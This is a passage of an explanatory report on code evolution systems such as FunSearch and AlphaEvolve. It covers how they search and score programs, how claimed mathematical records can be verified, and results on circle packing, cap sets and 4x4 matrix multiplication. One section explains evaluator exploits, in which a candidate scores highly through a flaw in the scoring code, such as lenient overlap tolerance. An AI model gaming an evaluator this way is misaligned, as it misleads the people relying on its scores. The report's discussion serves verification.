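# Can population-based search over AI-written code make discoveries beyond human expertise, and how can such claims be verified?

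## What is claimed, and what would count as a discovery beyond experts?

Code evolution is a way of searching for computer programs. A language model rewrites existing programs, other software runs and scores each new version, and the model then rewrites the high-scoring ones. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such system, FunSearch, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced its more general successor. Both teams worked at Google DeepMind, and other groups have since built similar open-source systems.

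The people who build these systems claim to have discovered mathematical objects, algorithms and designs that are better than anything human specialists had published. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe a scientific discovery as "a new piece of verifiable knowledge" about a notorious problem. A result must be both new and verifiable to meet this description, and it can be one without the other.

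### The parts of the method

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict which words or pieces of code come next. Given a program and a request to improve it, the model returns a plausible rewrite that is often wrong. Romera-Paredes and colleagues use the term "confabulate" for this tendency to produce plausible but false statements and code that fails. FunSearch therefore pairs the model with an automatic check that discards bad suggestions.

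The idea of breeding programs is older than language models. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1948 of a "genetical or evolutionary search" with survival value as its criterion. John Holland's 1975 work added the idea of keeping many candidates at once, which Turing had not thought of, and genetic programming, Koza's own field, applied it to computer programs. In code evolution, too, the stored programs form a population. The search repeatedly picks some of the better ones, changes them, scores the results and keeps the good ones. A run is one complete search from its starting program, and users may measure its budget in model calls, hours or dollars.

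A language model makes the changes to the code. Its edits partly reflect what the code does and any expert advice in its instructions, whereas genetic programming relied on random mutation and on splicing programs together (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*).

The score comes from the evaluator, code that tests a candidate (a program in the search, or the object that the program outputs) and returns a number. People write the evaluator, or at least approve it. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an AlphaEvolve user must provide a description of the problem in ordinary language, a starting program that may be quite naive, and the evaluator, which the system cannot modify. Every discovery claimed by this route therefore concerns a problem that someone has managed to turn into a score.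 The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find and easy to check. It excludes any problem that needs a person to run an experiment by hand, a limit that Novikov and colleagues acknowledge.

### Twenty-six circles in a square

One example is a geometry problem in which 26 circles must fit inside a square with sides of length 1 without overlapping. The circles can be any size, and the goal is to make the sum of their radii as large as possible.

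An answer is a list of 78 numbers: for each circle *i*, the coordinates of its centre (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) and its radius *rᵢ*. The answer is valid if no radius is negative and the following conditions hold:

- *rᵢ* ≤ *xᵢ* ≤ 1 − *rᵢ* and *rᵢ* ≤ *yᵢ* ≤ 1 − *rᵢ* for every circle, which keeps it inside the square;
- (*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*)² + (*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*)² ≥ (*rᵢ* + *rⱼ*)² for every pair of circles, which keeps them apart.

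That makes 104 comparisons with the walls and 325 between pairs. A few lines of code can check them all, reject the answer if any fails, and otherwise add up the radii.

Placing 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and one of radius 0.0414 in the gap between four of them easily gives a decent answer, with radii that sum to 2.5414. Finding a very good answer is hard because many arrangements can't be improved by any small shift but still aren't the best. As of 16 August 2026, the highest sum for 26 circles in Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, an online table of records, was 2.635983084918.

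That number is the best-known result, meaning the best published value at a stated date. It may or may not be the best possible value. The packing behind it is a construction, an explicit object whose existence proves a bound, in this case that the maximum is at least 2.635983. Showing that no packing does better would require an argument about all packings. AlphaEvolve's main use in mathematics is to find good examples, and Georgiev and colleagues separate that task from proving bounds that hold for every possible example. The date matters because the record can change within days. On 24 July 2026 the table gave 2.635977394754 for 26 circles, and three days later a better packing replaced it.

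### Five questions in one claim

Suppose a team announces that its search has discovered a better packing of 26 circles. The score is meaningful only if the evaluator correctly checks that the packing is valid. If the evaluator didn't check whether pairs of circles overlap, 26 circles of radius one half, all stacked at the centre of the square, would score 13. This would be an evaluator exploit, a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without solving the intended problem. A score of 13 would be obviously wrong, but smaller flaws are harder to notice. Because computers round numbers, programmers often let an evaluator accept tiny violations. If it accepts overlaps of up to one millionth, anyone can take a valid packing, enlarge every radius by half a millionth, and raise the score by 0.000013 without improving the arrangement.

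One test of a claimed discovery is whether it beats the best-known result. The two values that Packomania listed in July 2026 differ by less than 0.000006, and that evaluator's lenient scoring would add more than this to a score without any improvement in the result. Whether such a small difference matters is partly a choice. A geometer who keeps a table of records will want every digit, but *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) treats two results as equal when they agree within the default tolerance of a standard numerical library, roughly one part in 100,000. By that rule, the two July records tie.

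For 26 circles, the team claims only the packing itself, so the test covers the whole claim. If the team had instead evolved a program to pack *any* number of circles and scored it on 10, 20 and 30, anyone could check each packing the program produced, but the claim about all the other numbers would need a proof, or at least more tests.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best published result on an established open problem is a clear sign of novelty, because the model cannot have retrieved the answer from its training data. This holds only to the extent that the published record is complete, and often it isn't. Packomania first credited the packing of 27 July to its own software, then changed the credit on 1 August after a reader pointed out that Haowei Lin had published results two weeks before. Lists of open problems can also miss existing solutions. In *Towards Autonomous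 Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a different type of system, which writes proofs in ordinary language, on problems that a database listed as open. One of them, posed in 1980, was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection test for China's high-school mathematics olympiad team.

The last question is who or what produced the result. People choose the form of the answer, the evaluator and the instructions, and can build much of the solution into them. Gideoni and colleagues reprint the default prompt for the 26-circle problem in ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system. The prompt gives the model the record to beat, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and names a software library for tuning the radii. People also step in between runs. Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish an automatic inner loop, in which the system writes and scores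 programs, from an outer loop in which experts read the output, notice what went wrong and restate the problem. They watched 11 mathematicians set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. A result from the last of many experiments depends partly on what people learned from the earlier ones.

Credit also has to be divided between the language model and the evolutionary search. Researchers can test this by running a baseline, a simpler method given the same problem and budget. The simplest baseline is best-of-*N*, which draws *N* programs independently from the model and keeps the best, without revising any of them. If best-of-*N* finds an equally good packing, the model and the people who framed the problem deserve the credit, and the evolutionary search made no important contribution.

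### Exact objects and measured gains

The list of 78 numbers is a certificate, meaning data from which anyone can check the result exactly without trusting the search that found it. A sceptic can write the coordinates as fractions and do all the comparisons in whole-number arithmetic, which involves no rounding. One valid packing is enough, no matter how many attempts failed first or how noisy the search was. Mathematical claims in general have to meet a similar standard. According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, a mathematical discovery made by an AI method needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies that the result is correct.

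Many other claims rest on measurement. A program that forecasts demand, or an AI agent that answers exam questions, gets a score averaged over a sample of cases, and a different sample would give a different score. Search makes this problem worse because it keeps the highest of many such scores. Suppose 1,000 candidates would each answer half of all questions correctly in the long run, and each takes a test of 100 questions. If their errors are independent, chance alone spreads the scores around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the top scorer will typically get about 66 despite being no better than the others. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ, the expected excess of the top score among *N* equal candidates can be as large as about σ√(2 ln *N*), so a longer search inflates the top score more, though the growth is slow.

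A reader of a measured claim needs to know how many attempts the search made, although this number is irrelevant to a packing. The usual remedy is a held-out test, which measures only the final candidate, on cases the search never saw. But if a team looks at the held-out score, adjusts the search and tries again, those cases have become part of the search. Repeating the whole run several times also helps, since a single good run may be a lucky one. Even with these checks, a measurement isn't a proof. At best it supports a statement such as "better on cases like these, by about this much", and somebody still has to judge whether the cases resemble the ones that matter.

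### Beyond whose expertise?

A result can pass all these checks and still not clearly be "beyond human expertise", because the phrase has at least three meanings. It could mean that the result beats the published record, that it beats what experts would achieve with equal time and tools, or that it contains an idea experts lacked.

A milder version of this difficulty arose in genetic programming. Koza calls a result "human-competitive" if it meets any one of eight criteria, several of which can be met by only matching earlier human work. The Humies, an annual competition, began offering cash prizes for such results in 2004 (*Human-Competitive Awards 2004*). Three of Koza's criteria roughly match the three readings, and they require very different evidence.

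One reading of "beyond experts" requires a result at least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem whose solutions people have repeatedly improved. This reading uses the published record as its standard and is the easiest to check. Its value as evidence depends on how hard people had tried to improve the record. The circle-packing table goes back to packings that David W. Cantrell posted around 2011. The web page disappeared in 2012 and came back only in July 2026. In the meantime, another site showed the records for up to 40 circles, to three decimal places and without coordinates. Nine days after the table returned, Packomania reported that Everett Dutton of Gurobi, a company that makes optimisation software, had sent in improvements for 26 other numbers of circles. Records that can be beaten this quickly were probably never near the limit of what experts could do.

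Another of Koza's criteria is that the result holds its own in, or wins, a regulated competition with human contestants. This is much closer to a comparison with experts on equal terms, but few claims of new records include such a comparison. Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, say that experts could likely have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements by more traditional methods. They add that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and that they expect a traditional set-up to take significantly longer. This judgement from experienced users is useful, but it is not the result of a timed contest. Equal terms would also need careful definition, because the winner could depend on whether experts were given the same number of hours, the same amount of computing, or the same language model.

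The remaining reading is that a discovery must contain a new idea. Koza's closest criterion is that the result be publishable as new science whether or not a machine produced it. That is less strict, since journals publish plenty of competent work that contains no new idea. A record packing, for example, may be a familiar arrangement with slightly better coordinates. To tell whether it contains a new idea, someone has to study the packing, or read the program that made it, and compare it with what specialists already knew. Georgiev and colleagues make this distinction too. They found AlphaEvolve excellent at constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had had the time to assemble, but probably the wrong tool where progress requires a deep new insight.

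A result can succeed on one reading and fail on another. A packing that beats the record by a millionth succeeds on the first reading, but it fails on the second if a specialist with an ordinary optimiser matches it in an afternoon, and on the third if the arrangement is old. A program with a new idea in it might score below the record and go unreported. Feng and colleagues propose grading AI-assisted mathematics on two separate scales, one for how much of the work the AI did and one for how much the result matters, from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough. They also note that for the vast majority of research results, only a few experts are equipped to judge novelty and significance.

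## How does a population search over programs work?

Code-evolution systems all repeat one short cycle. In outline:

```
population = [starting program and its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = choose(population)
    prompt = task + examples + parent + their scores
    reply  = language_model(prompt)
    child  = apply(reply, parent)     # an edit, or a whole new file
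    score  = evaluator(child)         # runs the program under a time limit
    if the child ran and gave a valid answer:
        store or discard(child, score)
return the best program found
```

Systems differ mainly in how they choose, change and store programs.

### One cycle, step by step

The parent is the stored program that the model will change. Always picking the top scorer confines the search to one line of descent, while picking at random means that most of the parents are poor programs. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a rule that can be adjusted between these extremes. It ranks the programs from best (rank 1) to worst and picks the program of rank *r* with probability proportional to *r*^(−α). At α = 0, every program is equally likely. At α = 1, the best of four programs gets 48% of the picks and the worst gets 12%. As α grows, the rule approaches hill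 climbing, which always picks the best program.

The rule they favour also counts how many children a program already has. Each program gets a weight

*w* = σ(λ(*F* − *F*ₘ)) × 1/(1 + *N*),

where *F* is its score, *F*ₘ is the median score, *N* is its number of children and λ sets how much the score matters. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A median program with no children has weight 0.5. A top program whose first factor is 0.9 has weight 0.09 once it has nine children, so the search is then more than five times as likely to pick the untried median program.

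Next the system builds the prompt from the parent, a few other stored programs, their scores and instructions. FunSearch's prompts list two earlier versions of a function, the worse one first, and end with the header of a new version, for which the model writes the body. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two examples worked better than one, and that more than two added little. AlphaEvolve's prompts are longer and can include equations, research papers and the output of earlier programs.

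The model returns either an edit or a complete program. In AlphaEvolve, an edit specifies the exact lines to remove and their replacements, and ordinary software makes the swap. Edits suit long files, while complete rewrites make it easier to change a program's whole design. ShinkaEvolve uses both, along with crossover, in which the model receives two programs and combines them. The user marks the parts of the file that the model may change. If a reply changes anything else, ShinkaEvolve rejects it and prompts the model again.

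The evaluator then runs the new program. FunSearch throws away any program that crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer. What happens to a valid but mediocre program depends on how the system stores its population.

### A circle-packing program over several cycles

The simplest store holds one program. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) includes a log of such a search, which ran overnight on a home computer. Each program had to pack a square with circles for 12 different circle counts, including 26, and its score was the sum of all the radii. A new program replaced the current one only if it scored higher.

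The starting program tried many random layouts, improved each with a standard numerical optimiser, and scored 59.39. In the first cycle, the model, Claude Fable 5.1, changed the program to nudge the best packing so far and optimise it again, instead of starting afresh each time. The new program scored 59.49 and replaced the starting program. In the second cycle, the model added a pool of good packings to this program, among other changes, and the score rose to 59.66. The third reply contained no usable code. The fourth program started some packings from a honeycomb pattern and scored 59.90.

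The sixth program removed part of a packing and rebuilt it. The system discarded this program because it did not beat the one then in place, but kept a short description of the idea in a history that later prompts included, giving the model a record of what had already failed.

Progress slowed after the first five cycles, which cost $4.96 and added 0.57 to the score. The remaining nine cost $22.76 and added 0.02. The packings may have been nearly optimal by then, or the search may have been stuck on one kind of program. Sander suggests that a population might have explored more widely.

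*OpenEvolve* (2025), Asankhaya Sharma's open-source version of AlphaEvolve, did keep a population, and its 26-circle run started from a much weaker program. That program placed the circles in rings around a central one, and their radii summed to about 1.87. The sum rose to 2.18 by generation 10, with a hexagonal arrangement, and to 2.32 by generation 100, with staggered rows. The easy grid of 25 equal circles with a small one in a gap still has a higher sum, 2.5414.

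The big gain came when the program called a numerical optimiser to adjust all the centres and radii together, instead of listing positions. The sum rose to 2.634. The user had helped the search between two phases of the run by enlarging the population, adding an island and rewriting the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques.

### Keeping the population diverse

If a search stores only its highest scorers, it may soon hold dozens of versions of one program. This is a problem when the model seldom suggests the best approach. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) studied three geometry problems, including the 26 circles. Its case studies suggest that each problem has one family of high-scoring algorithms, which models propose readily for some problems and rarely for others. When models rarely propose it, running several searches in parallel raises the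 chance that at least one finds it.

One remedy is to split the population into islands, which are groups that evolve separately. FunSearch starts every island with the same program. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This replaces lines of search that have got stuck with copies of better ones. In ShinkaEvolve, programs occasionally migrate between islands, but each island's best program stays where it is so that the islands don't all become alike.

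Islands don't guarantee success. On one hard problem, only 4 of FunSearch's 140 runs reached the best result.

Another remedy is to keep the best program *of each kind*. The standard method, MAP-Elites, divides the possible designs into a grid of cells. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used it to evolve programs that build simulated walking robots out of weights and springs. It sorted the robots by height, width and mass, with 12 bands for each, which gives 1,728 cells. In each step, the search picks a filled cell at random, has a language model change the program in it, and simulates the new robot. The search stores the new program in the new robot's cell if that cell is empty or holds a robot that travels less far, and otherwise discards it. A tall, light robot doesn't compete with a short, heavy one, so a mediocre design can survive long enough to lead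 to a good one.

The user has to decide which features define a kind. Height and mass are obvious choices for a robot, but it is less clear what should separate two packing programs. FunSearch groups programs by their scores, so programs whose scores match on every test input form one group, however many there are. It picks a group, favoring high scores, and then picks a program from that group, favoring short ones. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's store draws on both islands and MAP-Elites.

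ShinkaEvolve also tries to filter out near-copies of existing programs before evaluating them. A separate model converts each program's code into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. If a new program's similarity to one already on the island exceeds 0.95, on a scale where 1 means identical, the system can reject it outright or ask a language model whether the difference matters. When Lange and colleagues tested this filter on circle packing, rejecting near-copies improved the results substantially, and adding the language model check improved them only slightly more.

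Near-copies also arise because separate calls to a model don't share information. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead requests several distinct programs in one reply. The number starts at five for each island. It rises after three rounds in a row that don't improve the island's archive, and falls after three in a row that do.

### Dropping weak candidates early

Running a program can take far more computing than writing it. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on one candidate. To avoid wasting that on a hopeless program, the user can arrange the tests in stages of increasing difficulty, and a candidate advances only if it does well enough in the earlier ones.

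Suppose a quick test takes 1 minute and the full test takes 60. Running the full test on 100 candidates takes 6,000 minutes. If the quick test eliminates 80 of them, both stages together take 1,300 minutes. The quick test may also eliminate a program that does badly on small cases but well on large ones, and this mistake would go unnoticed because the program never gets the full test.

*EvoAlloc* (2026) describes a system in which a separate component, the allocator, sets how much testing each candidate gets. For the 26-circle problem, it has only two options, a full evaluation or none.

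### From evolved robots to AlphaEvolve

Lehman and colleagues' robot experiments showed early on that a language model could make the changes in an evolutionary search. Their model was small, with 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and was trained on edits that programmers had made to real code. The prompt was a note like those programmers attach to their edits, such as "Small change to make_walker function." To compare the model with random mutation, the researchers put up to five bugs into a short program and asked for a repair in a single step. With five bugs, random mutation failed in all 100,000 attempts, while the model sometimes fixed them all. The robot searches still needed 1,024,000 evaluations per run.

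FunSearch, published in December 2023, applied the idea to open problems in mathematics and computer science. It used an existing code-writing model without further training, and typically ran 15 copies of the model alongside 150 evaluators. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. Novikov and colleagues list the typical differences:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
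| Programs sampled from the model | millions | thousands are enough |
| Time to evaluate one program | at most 20 minutes on one processor | can be hours, on many processors or AI chips |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Language model | small; larger ones don't help | benefits from the strongest models |
| Scores | one | can be several at once |

This comparison is the developers' summary and doesn't come from running both systems on the same problem. The fall from millions of samples to thousands also overstates the saving, because each sample may now take much more computing. A thousand programs that run for 1,000 seconds each take about 278 hours of processor time, the same as a million programs that run for one second each.

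Sharma released OpenEvolve in the same month as AlphaEvolve, whose code Google hadn't published. Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve in September 2025, designed to use fewer samples. Lange and colleagues report that it beat AlphaEvolve's 26-circle packing within 150 evaluations. TurboEvolve builds on OpenEvolve's islands and archive. Other groups have applied the same cycle to the code of AI agents.

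These systems are hard to compare by their published results. Xing and colleagues found reported budgets ranging from about 150 model calls in one ShinkaEvolve run to 204,800 candidates in one run of another system, ThetaEvolve. Most reports also give only the best of an unstated number of runs, so a new user can learn little from them about what to expect from a single run.

### Search mode and generalizer mode

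A user can ask AlphaEvolve for a program that directly outputs an answer, such as a list of circle positions. But calling a language model is slow, and a conventional optimiser can test an enormous number of arrangements in the time it takes to write one program. In its search mode, AlphaEvolve therefore evolves programs that search for the answer. Each program has a fixed time to run, 100 seconds in Georgiev and colleagues' example and 1,000 in Novikov and colleagues', and its score is the quality of the best object it finds. One model call can then lead to millions of quick trials.

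One of the programs that *EvoAlloc* reports for packing 26 circles is a search routine that starts from five different layouts. On each, it runs up to 35,000 steps of simulated annealing, a method that makes random moves and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. It then refines the positions of the centres and calculates the radii. Calculating the radii is easy because, once the centres are fixed, the rule against overlap becomes *rᵢ* + *rⱼ* ≤ *dᵢⱼ*, where *dᵢⱼ* is the known distance between two centres. These conditions are linear, so standard software can find the radii with the largest total. The program does this for every layout and returns the best packing.

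In AlphaEvolve's search mode, a new program usually receives the best object found so far and must improve it. Early in a run, the programs that do well make large gains from a crude start, while later ones specialise in fine adjustments. The final object may be the work of a chain of programs, so the last program may not be able to reproduce it alone. The code is also often hard to interpret.

Generalizer mode has the more ambitious aim of finding a single program that solves the problem for every size *n*. The evaluator runs each program on a range of sizes and combines the scores. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode to look for the smallest Kakeya sets, which are sets that contain a line in every direction. They worked in finite spaces, where each coordinate is a whole number from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*. Each program had to build a set for each of many large primes. Its score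 was the average size of these sets after adjusting for *p*, so a program would gain little by exploiting a peculiarity of one prime.

In this mode, the researchers found that giving AlphaEvolve less information sometimes worked better. When they wanted a rule that people could understand and that held for many sizes, they showed it the previous best solutions for small *n* only, which they think encouraged more fundamental ideas. The evaluator tested only some sizes, so they used other AI systems, and in some cases their own checking, to prove that the constructions worked in general.

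### Parallel runs and cheaper models

Georgiev and colleagues also measured how AlphaEvolve's speed and cost depend on how people run it. Most of these tests used one problem with a fast evaluator. The problem is to find a non-negative function whose overlap with a shifted mirror image of itself has the lowest possible peak, relative to the square of the area under the function.

In the first test, Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of threads, which are parallel workers that each call the model and evaluate programs while sharing their best results. They averaged 100 runs with 2 threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10, and 10 with 20. The runs with 20 threads beat the best published bound much sooner than those with 2, but made more model calls in total. Doubling the threads roughly doubles the rate of calls but cuts the time to a result by less than half. Using fewer threads therefore costs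 less but takes longer. They describe the results as noisy, and the 20-thread average comes from only ten runs.

They then compared a cheap model with one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Over 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same result. If both models read and write about the same amount per call, the expensive one costs roughly 7 to 15 times as much for that result. The cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run the cheap model many times, at a total model cost of a few dollars. That figure excludes the evaluator's computing, which doubles when the number of calls doubles because every program gets the same fixed time.

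The advantage didn't carry over to harder problems. The gap in the number of calls tended to grow with difficulty, and on one problem in finite geometry the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. But some runs that used only expensive models did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one as well. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a weaker model adds variety even though its ideas are worse on average, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

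Other developers also mix models. AlphaEvolve originally combined the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash with the slower, more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro. ShinkaEvolve adjusts the mix during a run, using models more often if their changes have brought the largest improvements. On circle packing, this did better than either a single model or a fixed mix.

### What people still supply

Someone first has to decide what the program should produce, and this choice can matter a great deal. Georgiev and colleagues got much better results when they asked for a search routine than when they asked for the mathematical object directly.

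The evaluator also needs careful design, because even a correct score may guide the search poorly. One of Georgiev and colleagues' problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. Counting the touching pairs would be a correct score, but it would not change as two cylinders moved closer together until they touched. A score based on the distances between the cylinders improves with each small move closer, and the search was faster and more successful with it.

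A good starting program can leave much less for the search to find. Romera-Paredes and colleagues usually gave FunSearch a skeleton, a fixed program with one important function left for the model to write. For bin packing, where the goal is to fit items of various sizes into as few bins as possible, the skeleton put each item into the bin with the highest rating, and the model wrote only the function that rated the bins. They found that skeletons improved results overall, although they also limit what the search can discover.

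The paper on Sander's experiment reports ten new circle-packing records. Its table shows that the starting program had already beaten all ten old records before the first cycle, and the cycles then improved those packings further.

Starting from good solutions can also limit a search. Lange and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve good existing solutions to ten programming-contest problems, and it improved the scores by about 2.3% on average. The new programs mostly stayed close to the starting ones, even though much larger improvements seemed possible on many of the problems, judging by the best human entries.

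Finally, people give advice in the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one experiment they asked for small Nikodym sets in a plane of *q*² points, where *q* is the square of a prime. In such a set, every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about *q* log *q* points, up to a constant factor. The researchers then ran it again and mentioned that a set leaving out about *q*^(3/2) points was possible, which is far more when *q* is large, but not how to construct one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of *q*^(3/2) points, and eventually reached the full amount.

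## Which mathematical records has the method broken?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have both beaten mathematicians' published records, but on most of the problems their developers tried, they only matched the best-known result. Several of the new records have since been beaten, some by people using ordinary numerical methods and some by newer AI systems.

### Cap sets

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are made of lists of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their entries are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one for each *n*. For *n* = 2, the maximum size is four, and the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set of that size.

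Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch for each *n* from 3 to 8. It matched the size of the largest known cap sets for *n* = 3 to 7. For *n* = 8, it found a cap set of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded on this hard problem.

FunSearch also improved the lower bound on how fast the largest cap set grows. In *n* dimensions, its size is roughly *Cⁿ* for some constant *C*. Mathematicians had raised the lower bound on *C* from 2.2173 in 2004 to 2.2180 in 2022. FunSearch raised it to 2.2202 by finding admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into enormous ones. According to Smith (2026) in *The Little Scientist*, finding one admissible set takes two million programs and $800 to $1,400 of cloud computing.

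Damek Davis, Paata Ivanisvili and Terence Tao maintain *A curated collection of optimization constants*, an online table of the best known bounds on about a hundred mathematical quantities. In June 2026 it still listed 2.2202 as the best lower bound on *C*. The best upper bound was 2.756, so the true value could be much higher. The maintainers check new entries only for basic plausibility and mark the least verified ones with an asterisk, which the cap set entry doesn't have.

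### Fifty problems, then sixty-seven

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, starting each time from a simple or random construction. They report that it rediscovered the best-known construction in 75% of cases, beat it in 20%, and so did worse in about 5%. With 50 cases, that would be 10 records and two or three failures. These percentages depend on how well the developers knew the literature, and Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of the system qualified the 75% with "to the best of our knowledge".

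Most of the new records came on problems suggested by two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Tao, who also advised on how to present them to AlphaEvolve. Because these problems weren't a random sample, the 20% success rate on their suggestions is a poor guide to how AlphaEvolve would do on problems chosen by someone else.

The gains varied widely in size. For a problem about packing hexagons into a larger hexagon, AlphaEvolve cut the larger hexagon's side from 4.000 to 3.942, or about 1.5%. Erdős's minimum overlap problem asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups so that no difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. AlphaEvolve lowered the best-known constant for this problem from 0.380926 to 0.380924. By June 2026 the table of constants gave 0.380868, so later searches had lowered it by more than ten times as much as AlphaEvolve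 did.

Georgiev and colleagues, who include Gómez-Serrano and Tao, later extended the list to 67 problems. They described every problem they tried, including those they tried only briefly. They reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best-known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others, but they gave no percentages. It fell short, for example, in the Nikodym search, which stalled until the researchers told it what size was possible. It also sometimes struggled when the score didn't change smoothly.

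Not all of the 67 problems had a record to break. Some already had proven answers, so the best possible outcome was a tie. Others are conjectures, where success would mean finding a counterexample. Crouzeix's conjecture, for instance, is that a certain constant in matrix theory is exactly 2, and a counterexample would raise the lower bound above 2. In June 2026 the table still listed a lower bound of 2. If the conjecture is true, no search could have done better, so it would be unfair to count this as a failure of AlphaEvolve.

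A few of the successes were modest. The new Kakeya sets, for example, improved only the smaller terms of a formula whose leading term was already optimal.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's most famous record is for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each of the 16 entries in the product of two 4×4 matrices is a sum of four products, so the textbook method uses 64 multiplications. Cleverer methods use fewer multiplications but more additions.

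In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on 4×4 matrices if each is divided into four 2×2 blocks. It then takes seven block products, each requiring seven multiplications, for a total of 49.

This works only because Strassen's method never changes the order of two factors. For numbers, *ab* = *ba*, but for matrices the two products usually differ. A method that doesn't rely on *ab* = *ba* can be applied to blocks, then to blocks inside those blocks, and so on. Older methods that need fewer than 49 multiplications for ordinary numbers can't be used in this way, so they don't count here.

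In the setting that does count, a method with *r* multiplications consists of products

*m*ₖ = (a weighted sum of entries of *A*) × (a weighted sum of entries of *B*), for *k* = 1, …, *r*,

and each entry of the answer must be a weighted sum of the *m*ₖ. Every product has 16 weights for *A*, 16 for *B* and 16 for its part in the answer. A method with 48 products therefore has 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights. They have to satisfy 16³ = 4,096 equations, one for each way of choosing an entry of *A*, an entry of *B* and an entry of the answer.

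AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for these weights, starting from a standard numerical optimiser. Novikov and colleagues scored each program by the smallest *r* it reached and by how many of its random starts reached it. Their evaluator rounded the weights to whole or half numbers before checking them, so that a method that was only approximately right would fail. Across the matrix sizes they highlight, AlphaEvolve improved 14 records and tied two. One tie was for 3×3 matrices, where the record remained 23.

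AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications. According to Novikov and colleagues, nobody had improved on 49 for ordinary numbers in 56 years. An earlier Google DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47, but only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0.

Applying the method repeatedly increases the saving. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes five levels of 4×4 blocks, so Strassen's method needs 49⁵ ≈ 282 million multiplications and the new one needs 48⁵ ≈ 255 million, about 10% fewer. For *n*×*n* matrices, the number of operations grows as *n*^2.807 with Strassen's method and *n*^2.792 with the new one, although theorists have methods with an exponent near 2.371 for gigantic matrices.

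AlphaEvolve's weights included complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. This does not matter if the matrices are already complex, but for real matrices it turns real multiplications into complex ones, each of which requires at least three real multiplications with the usual shortcut. Each level saves only one multiplication in 49, so making up for that factor of three would take more than 50 levels, and no computer could store a matrix large enough for that many.

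Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) removed this drawback in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They used the fact that *AB* = (*AV*)(*V*⁻¹*B*) for any invertible matrix *V*. Changes of this kind turn one multiplication method into another with the same number of products but different weights. They found a change that made all of AlphaEvolve's weights rational, so the method works wherever division by 2 is possible. They did the same for another of AlphaEvolve's records, which multiplies a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 one in 63 multiplications, down from 66.

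So the rational method is AlphaEvolve's method in another form, and the result required both AlphaEvolve's search and the mathematicians' work. Dumas and colleagues also mention an earlier announcement of a similar 48-multiplication result. In a second paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026), they report that that earlier version can't be rewritten without complex numbers.

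That second paper also deals with rounding errors, since both accuracy and the number of multiplications matter in practice. By one measure, the error bound grows as *n*^2.772 for Strassen's method, *n*^2.628 for the first rational version and *n*^2.335 for a new variant. By the measure most researchers use, Strassen's method is still slightly better.

In November 2026, Sedoglavic's online catalogue entry, *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, still listed 48 as the lowest known number of multiplications and credited the original method to AlphaEvolve. Later work listed in the entry has reduced the number of additions or the rounding error.

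### One bound from 2010 to 2026

The first autocorrelation inequality is the problem that Georgiev and colleagues used to test AlphaEvolve's speed and cost. It asks for the largest constant *C* such that

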